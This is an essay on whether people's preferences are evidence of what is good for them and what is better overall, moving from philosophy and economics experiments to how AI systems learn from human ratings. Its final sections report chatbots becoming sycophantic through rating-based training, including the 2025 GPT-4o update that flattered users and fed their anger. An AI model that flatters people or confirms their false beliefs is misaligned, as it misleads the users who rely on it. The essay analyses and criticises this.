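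Whether someone violated a person's autonomy is therefore a separate question from whether her preference is reliable. The boy might resent the trick when he is older, even if he agrees about the broccoli. A man who freely decides to like whichever dish comes first in the alphabet is fully autonomous, but his preference is not evidence that the dish is better.

Begon distinguishes how reliably a person judges her own welfare from how reliably she judges what justice requires. A wheelchair user may have arranged her life so well around a town with few ramps that she is right to say her life is going well, but the council may still owe her ramps.

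### New options, and people who have known both

One way to distinguish learning from distortion is to give people the option they lacked. The women in Nussbaum's village began to demand clean water and electricity after the government programme arrived, so their earlier acceptance of going without probably did not reflect a considered view that they were better off that way. A sceptic could say the programme had merely taught them new wants. Installing a tap would test this by showing whether the women go on using it after the organisers have left.

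Some preferences pass this test. Begon reports that many disabled people have refused cures doctors offered them, so they can't have preferred their condition merely because they had no alternative. But keeping a preference when a new option appears is weaker evidence than dropping it. Knetsch's students kept their mugs when they could have swapped them for chocolate, and a person offered a cure has far more to lose by swapping than they did.

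Another way is Mill's, which is to ask people who have known both situations. Smith and colleagues tried this in a 2006 study that compared people living with a colostomy with people who had had theirs reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. But the current patients had also once lived without a colostomy, so both groups had known both situations, and Mill's test doesn't settle who is right. The current patients may have adapted as the fox did. Or the former patients may remember mainly the first weeks after surgery, before they had learned to manage. Ratings the former patients gave while they still had a colostomy would help decide between these explanations. If someone was content with her colostomy then and remembers only misery now, her memory is probably at fault, but if she was miserable all along, the current patients should take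 her seriously.

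## From one person's good to what is better overall

The two groups of patients disagree about colostomies, but both are judging their own lives. People also have preferences about their children, their neighbours and the future of the world. Such a preference can be good evidence of what is better for the person who has it, or of what is better overall, without being evidence of the other.

### A career given up for a child

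Priya, a surgeon, gives up operating to stay at home with her son, who has severe epilepsy. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.9 if he needs her there and 0.3 if he would do as well with a paid carer. Her choice then supports the view that he is better off with her at home, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But if she would put his needs first whether or not it suited her, her choice is little or no evidence that leaving surgery is better for *her*, because that likelihood ratio is about 1.

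Her choice to leave may also be evidence that leaving is better overall, since she has compared her loss with her son's gain and few people know more about either. But she may have thought less about the patients she would have operated on, and she may not believe that leaving is better overall. If she thinks that more children would live if she stayed, but that she owes it to her son to be with him, her choice is evidence of what she thinks she owes him. We would have to ask her which outcome she thinks is best.

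In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways that concern for others can move people. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's welfare affects her own, and from commitment when she chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than another option would. A person who feels sick at news of torture shows sympathy, while one who feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it shows commitment.

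Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got it. But the first boy does have a reason to complain if he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of politeness.

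If Priya left because she couldn't operate without worrying about her son, leaving may be better for her too. Her brother could ask whether she would still have left if she could have stopped worrying. If so, relief wasn't her only reason. Even a wholehearted sacrifice can leave a person worse off. On Fanciullo's account, someone who is genuinely attracted to the idea of taking on a harm for another person gains something when she sees herself doing it, but the harm may easily outweigh this gain.

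### Malice and other people's lives

Victor hates his neighbour and supports a licence for an all-night bar beneath her bedroom. He wants whatever is worse for her, so his support is evidence that the bar would be bad for her. This evidence is stronger the better he knows her habits. His support is no evidence that the bar would be better overall, because he would want it however much harm it did.

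Victor may nevertheless enjoy his neighbour's sleepless nights. Harsanyi thought that a utilitarian should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the social total. Someone who holds only the evidential claim doesn't need this rule to discount Victor's opinion of the bar. She still has to decide whether his enjoyment makes the world better, and the fact that he wants it doesn't settle that.

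Spite is sometimes hard to separate from a sense of fairness. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let players in an experiment give up some of their own money to destroy other people's. Most did, and richer players tended to have more destroyed. A player who thinks someone got rich unfairly may be responding to a real injustice, though destroying the money leaves both poorer.

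Kind preferences about other people can also mislead an official who is adding up benefits. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If 30 residents would use the pool, 40 would use the theatre, and 30 admirers would use neither but vote for the pool, the pool wins by 60 votes to 40, although more people would benefit from the theatre. The admirers may know something about how much swimmers benefit from swimming, but the official shouldn't count them as 30 more swimmers.

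People who want to control what each other does can agree on something that is worse for both of them. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen imagines that Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would hate the book and would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Both therefore prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd. If we set aside their satisfaction at interfering, each would be better off if Lewd read it.

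### The duel

Many economists accept the Pareto principle, which implies that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank it higher. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) calls this principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it tries to link people's preferences with the general good. Broome finds it more sensible to link the general good with what is good for each person. If an option is better for everyone, there is a strong case that it is better overall. But the Prude and Lewd example shows that people can all prefer an option that is not better for any of them.

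False beliefs can produce the same kind of agreement. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each man gives himself a 90 per cent chance of winning, he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight.

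They can't both have a 90 per cent chance. If the first man's chance is p, the duel is worth:

first man: p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

second man: (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

The first man gains from fighting only if p is above 5/6, and the second only if p is below 1/6. No value of p satisfies both conditions, and the two expected values always add up to −4. An observer can infer from their agreement to fight that at least one of them is badly overconfident, even without knowing which man is the better shot.

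Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place. They propose a narrower rule, under which society should be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees how likely each outcome is. They prove that a society following this rule must value outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' values, and estimate probabilities by a weighted average of its members' estimates. If the two duellists have equal weight, a duel scores 1 − 5 = −4 whichever of them wins. Not fighting scores 0, so society should prefer it whoever is likely to win.

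Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest another test, under which agreement counts only if a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails this test, but swapping an apple for a pear passes because two people can like different fruit without either being wrong.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement spurious when people share a preference but not their reasons for it. He thinks this can happen even when nobody is uncertain about the facts. In his example, everyone in a poor country knows that a bridge to a richer neighbour will end the country's traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The cynics want the old ways to disappear, but would rather the poor didn't become better off and start demanding more political influence.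 The sentimentalists love the old ways and want to help the poor. With some invented scores, both groups can favour the bridge:

| Effect of the bridge | Cynics | Sentimentalists |
|---|---|---|
| The old way of life ends | +3 | −1 |
| Life is more convenient for the poor | −1 | +3 |
| Total | +2 | +2 |

Mongin thinks an observer should not endorse the bridge just because both groups want it. This is reasonable because, if the sentimentalists are right about the old way of life and the cynics are right about the poor, the bridge scores −2 and both groups are wrong to want it.

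But the agreement still seems to be some evidence. An observer who found both groups equally believable on both points could average their scores, and the bridge would still score +2. Mongin would object that averaging goes beyond the Pareto principle. That is true, but anyone who uses preferences as evidence has to decide how far to believe each person. Opposite reasons are also harmless when people judge only their own lives. If one partner likes a house for its garden and the other for its short commute, both can be right.

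Agreement can mislead even when people have the same reason and nobody has made a mistake. Mongin describes an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the other person drew a black one. If both say odd, both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

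Either answer alone would favour odd with a likelihood ratio of 41, but the two together prove that the number is even. The ratios don't multiply because the witnesses are not independent. If the number is odd, only one of them can have drawn a white ball. If they heard each other's answers, both would change their minds. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar problem for the rule that Gilboa and colleagues drew from the duel. The rule can commit society to a preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their information.

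### Using a platform one would rather nobody used

The two gentlemen agree to fight only because at least one is wrong about his chances. Even people with no false beliefs can reach an outcome that many of them dislike, because each chooses only for herself. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of this with more than 1,000 American college students. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

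The researchers used a series of offers to find out what it would take for each student to deactivate her account for four weeks. They told students that some choices might have real consequences. First, she chose for herself alone, while everyone else stayed on the platform. Then she chose again, supposing that the researchers had also offered the other participants at her university money to leave. Finally, she chose whether *all* the participants, including her, should leave. The researchers would pay the others whatever they needed, so she didn't have to worry about them losing money. The table gives the average answers.

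| Choice | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leave when the others have had offers too | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Make everyone leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 90 per cent of users wanted to be paid to leave the platform on their own. Yet 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave, even without payment. On average, TikTok users thought they were $24 worse off than if nobody at their university used it. They thought leaving on their own would make them another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so staying avoided the larger loss.

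A student's use of TikTok is therefore good evidence that using it is better for her than being left out, but much weaker evidence that she is better off because the platform exists. In the TikTok experiment, 40 per cent of users preferred to keep everyone's accounts, compared with 17 per cent of the 336 non-users. Learning that a student in the experiment used the app should raise an observer's probability that she wanted to keep everyone's accounts from about 29 to 40 per cent.

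*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports why users stay on a platform they would like everyone to leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40 per cent of the TikTok users and 76 per cent of the Instagram users. But persuading everyone to leave together might not be enough, because users still wanted $39 or $37 to leave even when others were also offered money to do so. Many would therefore be tempted to return.

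The exact figures are uncertain. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who liked the platforms most may have refused. The mass deactivation depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers never did. When users were asked instead whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would. By that measure Instagram is less popular than TikTok, but the choices about the whole university suggest the opposite.

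Some students may also have disapproved of how others spend their time, as Prude did. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the method itself produced negative answers, and students on average wanted everyone to keep those apps. This makes a general dislike of phones or technology companies an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out disapproval of social media in particular.

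### Ranking whole worlds

Philosophers often ask people to rank large-scale outcomes and use the answers as evidence of which is better. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the second, the reverse is true. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better. If it is better, the value of a world depends on more than those totals.

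The ranking has some merits as evidence. Nobody lives in either world, so people have no stake in the answer, and most don't derive it from a theory. But they may be relying on a rule that is useful in ordinary life, where rewarding virtue encourages more of it, even though Ross stipulates that both worlds contain the same amount of virtue. Some may also like to see bad people suffer, which we could test by making the vicious mildly happy in both worlds and asking again. The ranking would be stronger evidence if people raised in traditions with different views of punishment shared it.

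Even popular rankings can't all be correct if they conflict. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared populations roughly like these:

- A: ten billion people with excellent lives
- A+: the same ten billion, and another ten billion whose lives are worse but well worth living
- B: twenty billion people, all with lives a little better than the average in A+

Many people think A+ is no worse than A, since it only adds good lives, and that B is better than A+, since it is more equal and has a higher average. Yet they also think B is worse than A. If "better than" is transitive, at least one of these three judgments is false. Suppose we had thought each judgment 80 per cent likely, independently of the others. Once we see that they can't all be true, the probability of each falls to 59 per cent.

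Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), takes seriously the possibility that "better than" is not transitive. If it isn't, such conflicts would be weaker evidence of a mistake, but we could no longer infer that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

When rankings conflict, we can trust some more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's case of a man with an implanted device that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, with a negligible increase in pain. He can never turn it down. He prefers to go up at every step, but eventually he is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

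His thousand small preferences conflict with one large preference, for setting 0 over setting 1,000. Even if each small preference had only a 0.1 per cent chance of being mistaken, independently of the others, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake. He could easily make one by treating a pain he can't notice as no pain at all. The large preference doesn't depend on such a fine comparison, so it is probably the one to trust.

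Preferences can also fail to reflect how many individuals are affected. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent birds from dying in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each person saw only one of the numbers, and anyone who saw all three would surely have agreed that saving more birds is better. But the offers hardly changed when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, so they are almost no evidence of *how much* better it is.

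Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Most people find this hard to believe, but John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers. Someone who tries to picture a trillion such lives probably pictures much the same crowd as she would for a billion, and so gives the extra people almost no weight.

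The comparison of A with B is easier to check because it doesn't need billions of people. We could ask about an island with ten excellent lives and another with twenty slightly less good ones. If people still prefer the smaller population, an inability to imagine large numbers doesn't explain their preference. If most switch to the larger one, their original preference for A was probably weak evidence that A is better.

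## Learning human values from preference data

Companies that build AI systems collect far more comparisons than anyone could read, and train their systems to produce whatever people tend to choose. If those choices are poor evidence of what is better, a company may not find out until people are using the system. By contrast, a philosopher who asks a few hundred people to compare two imaginary islands can read their answers and think about what might have gone wrong.

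Chatbot developers mostly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks one. From many such picks, a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people tend to pick. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers without changing too much in other ways.

Other systems learn from what people do. A video service may treat watch time as a sign of what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program estimates which goals would explain a person's recorded actions, such as how they drive.

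### Choices with random errors

Developers don't assume that people always choose the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, which gives each option a value u and makes people more likely to choose options with higher values:

P(chooses A) = e^(βu(A)) ÷ (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B)))

The number β measures how closely choices follow values. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B. A person then chooses A over B with probability 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.95 if β is 3. If β is 0, the probability is 0.5, however much better A is.

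We can turn this into a likelihood ratio. Suppose β is 1 and one option is worth 1 more than the other, but we don't know which. The probability of choosing A is 0.73 if A is better and 0.27 if B is better, so choosing A has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favor of A being better. If β is 0, the ratio is 1.

A developer works backwards from the raters' choices to the scores. If 73 per cent of raters pick A, and the developer sets β at 1, the reward model should score A about 1 higher than B. The choices don't determine β, since a difference of 2 with a β of 0.5 would also produce 73 per cent. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants to rank the answers, because A scores higher either way.

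A more serious problem is that the model treats every departure from value as random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but many human errors push in one direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give framing, anchoring and misjudged probabilities as examples.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to confirm that antibiotics will cure his cold. One answer corrects him and the other agrees. The correction is worth 1 more to him, but the raters share his belief and like seeing it confirmed, which affects their choices as much as an extra 1.5 of value would. As a result, 62 per cent of raters pick the agreeing answer, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. With ten times as many ratings, the developer could estimate that difference more precisely, but the model would still favour the worse answer.

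### What behaviour alone cannot settle

A program might do better if it learned people's errors along with their values. Owain Evans and colleagues have done this for particular errors, such as bias towards the present, but they decided in advance which errors to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without some such assumption, we can learn nothing about what people value from their behaviour.

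Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. A reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and so contains all of the agent's good sense and all her mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is some planner that turns the one into the other.

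Beth, who bought ice cream after resolving to give it up, could be any of these people:

- She values exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She values nothing, and does everything by reflex.
- She values whatever she does less than any alternative, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.
- She cares about her health and also enjoys ice cream, and her willpower sometimes fails.

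With the details filled in, all four descriptions predict the same purchases in every shop. They also predict the same remarks, since saying "I shouldn't" is part of Beth's behavior too. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation.

When theories fit the facts equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the Beth who never makes a mistake needs a full description of her behaviour and one short rule, which gives a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. A program for the Beth with weak willpower must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.

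In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of human error would have to include that difference and many others. The sensible explanation is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones, so someone who prefers simpler explanations will choose an absurd one.

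Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. But simplicity also fails in a way that doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can take the sensible explanation, reverse all of Beth's values, and reverse her planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever she values. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and in any ordinary programming language its program is hardly any longer. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether Beth wants to be healthy or ill.

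Yet people judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Hausman's platitudes about welfare would serve the same purpose. Someone who assumes that people usually want to be well can reject the interpretation that Beth wants to be ill. So the result rules out learning values from behaviour *alone*, but leaves open how much a program could learn with a few such assumptions.

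### Long sessions and unhappy users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make one such assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* and apply it to online platforms. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The impulsive self goes on to the next video whenever the last one appealed to it. The considered self looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real preferences. Bernheim and Rangel would not do this on the evidence of choices alone.

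They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping he would take it away. Like the host, the platform in the model is trying to make its users better off, but it can only observe how long they stay.

Suppose the considered self gets a value of v from each video, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each video there is a probability q that she wants more. Once she has had enough, there is still a probability p each time that the impulsive self carries on to another video. These extra videos give her nothing and still cost her W. The expected results of a visit are:

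videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table takes v as 2 and W as 1.

| What the platform offers | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos with no pull on the impulsive self | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting videos | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Still more tempting videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| The most tempting she will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
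| Videos that interest her for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A user who watches ten videos may gain a lot or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from the length of her visit. If the platform can change only how tempting the videos are, and it maximizes the time she spends watching, her net benefit will be zero. She decides on reflection whether to open the app, so if the videos were any more tempting she would stop visiting, and a platform that took long visits as a sign of satisfaction couldn't explain why.

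According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a user may at first gain as videos become more tempting, and lose only beyond a certain point, if the more tempting videos are also more valuable. They suggest that platforms combine their usage records with other data, even a small amount, to find out what kind of content they have.

In their model, whether someone visits at all is better evidence of benefit than how long she stays. This may be less true of real platforms, where some visits are probably habit, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment suggested.

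### Flattery learned from ratings

An answer that agrees with the user may be a chatbot's equivalent of a tempting video. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tends to agree with or flatter people when it shouldn't. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues examined comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful.

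Training can turn a modest bias in the ratings into a much larger one in the chatbot. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In the antibiotics example, 62 per cent of raters preferred the agreeing answer, which gave it a score 0.5 higher. Suppose the chatbot originally agreed with the mistake 30 per cent of the time. Gentle training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65, raising this to 41 per cent. Training four times as strong multiplies the odds by e^2, or about 7.4, raising it to 76 per cent, which is higher than the share of raters who preferred agreement.

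The effect is smaller if the chatbot rarely agrees with users' errors to begin with. If it had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the stronger training would raise that to about 7 per cent. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, answers that agreed with the user often scored differently from answers that corrected the user, and this difference predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour would change.

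Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

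Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company relied on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Those reactions were far from an independent check, because the model had been trained partly on users' reactions. Anything that made people like a flattering answer in training would also make them like it in the test. The testers' unease came from a different source and deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

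OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. So the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

Controlled experiments give better evidence of what flattery does to people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side, on average, in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

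Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

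If these people were in the wrong, they preferred the chatbot that left them with the less accurate view. But no group of readers had voted on their conflicts, as the Reddit users had on the posts, and some of these people may have had nothing to apologise for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked at why people choose flattery. They had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study, people rated a flattering chatbot higher than a neutral one for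 emotional support but not for practical information.

So a preference for the flattering chatbot is good evidence that it makes people feel understood, but weak evidence that it gives better advice. Feeling understood is also a benefit, and it would be a mistake for a developer to ignore it. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for longer-term harms in another study, in which people discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. By the end, people assigned the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others.

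This difference is small. A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattered group about 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had also classed the measure as exploratory. Because they assigned the chatbots at random, the study doesn't show whether the people who would *choose* flattery are the ones it leaves less satisfied.

### Whether preferences are the right target

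One response to such results is that developers are aiming at the wrong thing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel considered designing AI to follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, or what is morally right. He found problems with each, and thought that people who disagree about morality would need to find fair principles for AI that they could all accept.

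Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as basic because people construct them from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out most of what matters. A woman may prefer a blunt answer about her business plan because she values honesty, or because she wants a quick reply. If a system records only the preference, it has no basis for deciding how to respond when the honest answer is a long one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards.

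A good assistant wouldn't tell the man that antibiotics cure colds, even if many raters liked that answer. But "be a good assistant" doesn't settle how firmly to challenge someone who has fallen out with his brother. To decide that, developers would have to ask people, and so rely again on expressed preferences or judgments. But they could ask narrower questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse people's judgments about a particular standard with their preferences all things considered. A rater's judgment about which answer is more accurate is more direct evidence of accuracy than her overall preference, which also reflects how each answer made her feel.

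Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. Economists can't exclude the distorted preferences without a standard that comes from outside the preferences themselves, a problem critics of informed preferences have also raised. Even choosing what to ask takes some understanding of values. To find out whether a man values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about cases where telling the truth would hurt him, so she must already know roughly what integrity is.

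Edelman and colleagues therefore want "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why, and separate values such as love and responsibility from cravings and fads. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical. It also faces the problem they raise for economists, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a value. They appeal to changes of mind that people would endorse on reflection, but a developer can misjudge what a person would endorse, just as an economist can misjudge what a person would prefer if informed.

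Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a system that assigns a number to every option can't represent two options as on a par or incommensurable, because it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Some systems instead keep their objectives separate and list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. But Wang points out that such a list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, so two options can be on the list without the choice between them being hard.

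Suppose raters split evenly between two pieces of career advice. The noisy-choice model treats the two as equally good and, at β = 1, predicts that if one improves by 0.2, 55 per cent of raters will choose it. If the split stays even, individual raters may have no settled preference, or half may strongly prefer one piece of advice and half the other. To tell which, the developer would need to ask the same people more than once. Wang thinks a system might be designed to recognise hard choices but would still lack the autonomy people have to resolve them without picking arbitrarily.

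Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Their sample stops in 2024 and probably overrepresents work on preferences, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, including some of the main papers on training with human feedback.

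Smart and colleagues add that researchers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. A model that learned to judge from human ratings will tend to repeat the errors in them. A developer who counts its judgments as further evidence makes the same mistake as someone who counts the followers of Goldman's guru.

### Correcting for known errors

These are good reasons not to make satisfying preferences a system's only goal. A developer who accepts these reasons can still use preferences as evidence, provided that she models the errors in those preferences and lets other evidence overrule them. OpenAI says the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about how people think, combined with enough data, will let us infer the rest.

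Suppose the developer in the antibiotics example shows the same two answers to people with no opinion about antibiotics, and 73 per cent of them prefer the correction. Among people who believe that antibiotics cure colds, only 38 per cent do. In the noisy-choice model with β at 1, the correction therefore scores 1 higher than the other answer in the first group and 0.5 lower in the second. If the correction is equally valuable to both groups, believers are adding a bonus of 1.5 to the answer that agrees with them. The developer can subtract this bonus from that answer's score, which puts the correction ahead by 1.

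Knowing about the bonus also changes how much a developer can learn from each rating. Suppose one answer is better by 1, but the developer doesn't know which. A believer's vote for the agreeing answer then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, while a believer's vote for the correction has a ratio of about 5, because it goes against the bias.

Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction. They subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to prevent training from making the chatbot endorse false beliefs more often than before. Their definition of sycophancy requires knowing which beliefs are false, so the correction depends on evidence from outside the ratings, such as medical textbooks.

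The developer can't look up in a textbook whether the man should apologise to his brother. She could measure the bonus on factual questions and assume it is the same for personal advice, much as Hausman's economist extends her trust from choices that platitudes settle to those they don't. But the bonus may differ for advice. Suppose it is only 0.5 there, and an agreeing answer and a challenging one are equally good. If the developer subtracts the 1.5 she measured on factual questions, she will conclude that the challenging answer is better by 1 and train a chatbot that argues with people for no good reason.

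The developer could ask people a month later whether the advice helped, when the pleasure of being told they were right has had time to fade. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But people can adapt to an adviser as they adapt to other circumstances. A man who has lost touch with his brother may by then be quite satisfied with the chatbot that told him not to call, so the developer would learn more if she could also ask the brother.
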